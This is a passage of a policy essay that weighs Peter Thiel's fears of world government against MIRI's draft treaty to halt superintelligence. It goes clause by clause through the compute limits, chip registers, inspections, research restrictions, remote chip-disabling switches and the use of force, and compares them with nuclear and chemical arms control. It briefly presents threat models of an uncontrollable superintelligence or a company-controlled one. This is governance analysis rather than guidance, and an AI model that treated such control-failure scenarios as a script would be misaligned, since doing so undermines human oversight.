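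A paper Thiel presented in 2004 raises a more serious problem than his holdings do, because it concerns his beliefs. Bullard reports that he proposed "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services" as the way to "a truly global pax Americana", and wanted it to operate outside the checks and balances of representative democracy. He was frightened then, soon after the attacks of 2001, and his proposal was very close to the kind of bargain he now warns against. He may have changed his mind. If so, his example supports the claim that fear makes people accept secret power, and also shows that they may do so in the name of resisting an enemy rather than uniting the world.

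Palaver told Bullard that he sees in Thiel "traces of deep fear" of death and terrorism, and added that "if your main thing is seeking protection, you play with fire". Palaver was talking about Thiel personally rather than about treaties, but Thiel makes a similar criticism of other people, that seeking protection out of fear is dangerous.

### The claim that Leo XIV helps China

At the Aspen Ideas Festival in 2026, Thiel argued, without invoking the Antichrist, that China could win the race to build more advanced AI if Americans listen to Pope Leo XIV and slow down. He said Leo had inadvertently served as a "Chinese communist agent" by publishing an encyclical that called for strict regulation of AI, according to Common Dreams, which relays a CNN report. Thiel had made a similar claim to Cowen in 2024, saying that effective altruists were doing what the Chinese Communist Party wanted by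 trying to stop large language models.

This argument is partly reasonable, because a pope has more influence in a democracy with tens of millions of Catholic voters than in a one-party state that supervises its own bishops. If his appeal slowed only American AI labs, China would gain. But Leo asks for international institutions as well as a slower pace, and a verified agreement that also slowed China would not give it that advantage.

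Thiel's other argument is that people should fear that kind of agreement. Anyone who accepts both arguments must reject slowing AI alone, because China would win, and slowing it together with China, because that would prepare the way for a world state. That leaves only racing, even though Thiel grants that AI might be catastrophic. Fear of China then persuades people to accept a great concentration of power because the alternative seems worse, which is the same effect he attributes to fear of Armageddon.

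Thiel has also doubted whether winning the AI race would be safe. In the conversation with Cowen, he wondered whether an American lead that China could not match might push Beijing to invade Taiwan "in the next year or two" instead of waiting another decade. If that danger is real, an agreement that slowed both countries would give China less reason to attack.

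## Whether an AI treaty would give governments authoritarian powers

Thiel's claim that stopping dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke" is easier to judge against a treaty text. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, each with notes on similar earlier agreements. Campaigners had written halt treaties before, such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

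Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduce the MIRI draft in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They admit there that they are "not policy experts".

### What the draft requires

Under Article I of the draft treaty, each party gives up developing superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training a system whether it will have that ability. The draft therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during training, which is easier to measure.

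| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
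| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s, which are specialised AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The chips would take about a week to reach the first training limit and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. That upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale without an exemption.

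Each government would have 120 days to find every cluster above the chip limit, move it into a declared facility and register its location and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. An international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would monitor chip factories and data centres with resident inspectors, cameras and power measurements. If it could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country.

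The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or AI chips more efficient. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research in the prohibited category. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

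An Executive Council would supervise all this. The council's members in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) are "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, each with a veto. Governments could use sanctions and visa bans against a violator and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes.

The draft does not come close to monitoring every keystroke, because it leaves home computers alone. It does involve watching people, though, because it limits research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a system of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so inspectors would have to shrink the 16-chip limit at the same rate to keep the same degree of control. The limit would be about five chips after one year and a fifth of a chip after four, which is roughly an ordinary home computer. A treaty that limited only chips would therefore lead to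 something like what Thiel describes in about four years. The draft avoids this by restricting a few thousand or tens of thousands of researchers instead of everybody with a computer.

That is a reasonable trade-off if the limits on research hold. If they fail, governments will again face pressure to monitor ordinary computers, and officials who give in will be able to say truthfully that the technology left them no choice.

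### The secular fear of a lasting tyranny

The American economist Bryan Caplan estimates a 5 percent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more (*The totalitarian threat*, Caplan, 2008, quoted on his Econlib blog, 2008). He concedes that this involves guesswork. He also warns that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring about this one.

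His reasoning, from an earlier post at Econlib (2005), is that a dictatorship lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. As long as freer countries exist, a dictatorship has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn may weaken that belief. Mikhail Gorbachev, who travelled in Western Europe and Canada before he came to power, is an example. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so its rulers could keep their successors ignorant.

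This explains how Thiel's worry about having "no outside left" could come true. It applies only weakly to the MIRI draft, which leaves nearly two hundred countries with their own schools, newspapers and armies. The draft does remove one field in which a closed society might fall behind, so it might make isolation a little easier for a dictator. But Caplan also wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". An obedient superintelligence would help solve that problem more than any treaty, because it would never retire or lose faith in the regime.

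In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom describes a hypothetical system of full surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software examines the recordings for suspicious acts, and an officer can then question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, watching everyone on earth would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

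Bostrom designed this example for weapons that anyone could make from common materials, so it would fit AI only if training took little enough computing power to run on home computers. He also warns of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a government might build a surveillance system early, for use in emergencies, and never abuse it, but leave it for a worse successor to switch on. He declines to say whether the benefits outweigh such dangers, which he discusses only briefly because he considers them well known. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects that scholars who look for new benefits of strong government should look just as hard for new harms. That seems right, because AI can now analyse more recordings than any secret police force ever had the staff to watch.

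Article VII of the MIRI draft lists, among the possible methods of verification, hardware that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. This device deserves the word "turnkey". The blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) attacked an earlier MIRI paper over similar switches and called the paper an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". The post is too sweeping about the rest of the programme, but its objection to the switches is reasonable. As hospitals, banks and newspapers come to depend on AI chips, whoever can turn the chips off gains power over those institutions.

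The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes the familiar objection that nobody could leave a world government. It adds that voters, who already know little about what national governments do, would know even less about a global one. The concern about voters' knowledge also applies to the draft, since very few voters could tell whether an official who changed 10²⁴ to 10²³ had protected them or overreached.

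### What treaty advocates reply

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but their main answer is that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". They argue that if a company learned to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would command it, with little public oversight. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* also stresses that a handful of very large private companies are racing to build such systems.

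This reply is in tension with MIRI's main argument for a halt, which is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If that is right, the race ends in extinction, not tyranny. The tyranny argument is a good one for people who think the companies will succeed in controlling what they build. It means that a believer who fears a world ruler has a reason to want a halt whether or not superintelligence can be controlled. It will not persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or very far off, because to that person the treaty would create new powers without preventing anything.

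The numbers on each side do not settle the question either. Scher and colleagues argue from a 10 percent chance of human extinction, which they attribute to many experts. Caplan's 5 percent is the chance of a lasting world tyranny arising by any route over a thousand years. To compare the two risks, we would need to know how much this particular treaty lowers the first and raises the second, and neither estimate measures those effects.

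Advocates also say that chips are traceable because, though numerous, they come from few factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Large data centres are also hard to hide because satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat.

But Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a data centre that could exceed the training limit in under three hours. Once inspectors are in the factories, they can trace new chips, but chips sold years earlier are much harder to trace. China is also building its own supply chain. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged that even after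 inspectors find the chips, it is difficult to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on self-interest. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on their book's website, argues that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, since it would be racing toward its own death. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) also appeals to national interest, and Soares defended joint action by the United States, China and other countries in a Carnegie Endowment interview, *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025). If every government saw the danger this way, enforcement could be light. Yudkowsky and Soares do not count on that, and they accept military force against a country that presses ahead, even if it escalates to war.

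Their argument implies that the treaty becomes possible only when governments are very frightened, which is exactly when Thiel and Caplan think people hand over too much power. The best protection would be to agree on the limits of the inspectors' powers beforehand, while people are calm enough to argue about them. MIRI's path to adoption could help, because it starts with a joint declaration and the exchange of information, and reaches binding limits only after the two countries have tested their inspection methods.

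Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares appears to have answered Thiel's Antichrist lectures directly. The closest to a reply is Yudkowsky's article in *The Atlantic*, quoted in Gizmodo's report on Thiel's charge, in which he asks governments to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty", restraining all the companies at once. Others in Yudkowsky's circle have taken the danger of tyranny seriously. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement that Thiel suspects, draws on Caplan's chapter. People who study lasting totalitarianism in order to prevent it seem unlikely to be indifferent to it.

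### How far nuclear and chemical inspections are a precedent

The nuclear and chemical treaties show that inspectors can work in many countries without governing any of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declared 97 production plants, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

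Both sets of inspectors have also missed violations. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013, declared its stocks, and used sarin again in 2017.

Such failures matter more for AI. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit for limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries, which is a success by ordinary standards, but four of those countries (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) built their bombs despite efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues say that nobody may build a superintelligence "even once", and a record with four failures cannot show that inspections would meet that standard. Advocates of a treaty therefore have to hope that AI is easier to police than uranium, or else ask for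 stronger powers than nuclear inspectors have. If they ask for stronger powers, the inspectors' record is no longer evidence that those powers are safe.

AI is easier to police than nuclear material in some ways, because many countries have uranium but very few can make advanced chips, and chips become obsolete within several years. It is harder in other ways. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a forbidden calculation leaves almost no trace once it is over. Nuclear inspectors aim to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within about a month, but a data centre with 100,000 chips could cross the treaty's limit within hours, so AI inspectors would have to watch continuously. They would also see more personal information than nuclear inspectors do, since training data can include medical and bank records.

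The research limits have the weakest precedent. One country, the United States, has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen, but that law is disputed. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, foreign officials do not question scientists about their work since changing jobs.

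The MIRI draft's precedents include the United Nations inspections in Iraq, which went wrong in the way opponents fear. After the Gulf War, the UN sent a special commission to disarm Iraq, and it destroyed many weapons. But in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Four years later the United States and Britain used the disarmament regime as part of their case for invading Iraq, citing weapons that a new team of inspectors had failed to find and that no longer existed.

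Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement. It is one, but it did not end the dispute. Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors the following month, and by 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

### Testing the draft clause by clause

A believer who distrusts world government could still accept a treaty that lets states and smaller bodies handle what they can, gives nobody unchecked power, and allows members to withdraw. Much of the MIRI draft fits that description.

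Articles IV and V pass where they leave small users alone, since a student, a hobbyist or a small firm needs no permission from anyone. The chip register also passes because it follows subsidiarity. National authorities do the searching, owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, and the international agency only checks. But the deadline needs correcting. Governments must find every cluster within 120 days, while an appendix to the same document gives two years as the expected time for finding the smaller ones. Nearly every country would be in breach for most of that time, and the council could choose which of them to punish. Later deadlines for smaller clusters would solve this.

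The draft's rules for medium-sized training violate subsidiarity. Suppose a university in Brazil wants to train a Portuguese language model with 10²³ operations, a tenth of the forbidden amount. It must submit its code, open its data to inspection, and wait for an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, to sign. Either may refuse, and the draft does not limit the grounds. The Chinese inspector could object to books about the Tiananmen massacre, and the American could protect an American company from competition. Pope Francis wanted legal limits to stop a few countries from forcing their culture on weaker ones, but this clause contains no such limits. Brazil's own regulator should approve such training on published technical grounds, while the agency audits a sample and hears appeals.

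Article VII is acceptable on cameras and power meters but not on switches that turn chips off remotely. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use them. For the switches, that could mean requiring an order from a court in the country where the chips are. Removing the switches from the article would be simpler, since on-site inspectors can make sure the owner turns the chips off.

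The research clauses partly guard against authoritarian power, since each country enforces them through its own agency and laws. But the technical body can change what counts as prohibited, subject only to a veto by the United States or China. Its director can also make urgent changes that last thirty days without asking anyone first, and the text doesn't bar the director from renewing them. The draft lets a researcher's home government sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct, but this would do little to protect a Chinese scientist whose own government is the danger. At a minimum, the treaty should list the forbidden techniques by name, bar repeated emergency orders, protect criticism of the treaty itself, and give researchers a lawyer of their choice.

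Article X's whistleblower protection is the best clause in the draft from this point of view. It requires governments to offer asylum to people who expose violations, which would give some individuals a means of escape they lack today. The clause covers people who report hidden chips, and it should also cover anyone who reports that a government is using the treaty's inspections to hunt dissidents.

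Other parts of Article X also fail. The agency must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which should worry other countries after Iraq. A surprise inspection also needs the consent of both council members, so either can block an inspection of itself. The draft borrows these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Adopting that rule would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't guarantee that inspections happen. By 2022, 25 years after the convention took effect, no country had dared to request such an inspection.

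The inspection rule reflects the design of the whole council, which divides power well between Washington and Beijing but hardly at all between those two and everyone else. Neither can extend the treaty without the other, but they alone pay for the agency, appoint its director and judge disputes, and under Article XIV they can amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. A council like the atomic agency's 35-member board, with seats for poorer countries and a separate court, would be slower, and Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can act fast. They could keep a small committee for emergencies and still require all members to ratify any new power.

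Article XII, on the use of force, fails most clearly. Any party with "credible evidence" that a country is building superintelligence may attack it, even if that country never joined the treaty. The attacker decides whether the evidence is credible. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. John XXIII wrote that powerful nations may not impose a world authority on others, and this article would let them do so by force. The draft forbids annexation and regime change and requires the attacker to explain itself publicly. Those are real limits, although Iraq shows that a public explanation can be a weak safeguard.

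Scher and colleagues base the clause on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not obviously an armed attack. A better clause would require independent judges to confirm the evidence before any strike. In most cases there would be time for this, because a large data centre takes many months to build and satellites can monitor its construction.

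The right to withdraw is mostly nominal. A state may leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it could still be attacked afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go further than any earlier treaty they found, although a state that could leave with its chips could resume the race at once. A country that left would lose one industry while keeping its army, laws and borders. That is a heavy loss, but it is different from what the Netziv saw at Babel, where the builders let nobody leave.

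An amendment could let a departing state keep its chips for ordinary uses, as long as inspectors stayed in its data centres. Another could let all the members end the treaty together. The draft has unlimited duration, and the conditions for lifting the ban appear only in the commentary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for twenty-five years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. A halt treaty could run for ten years at a time and lapse unless two thirds of its members renewed it. However, a government that expected it to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race.
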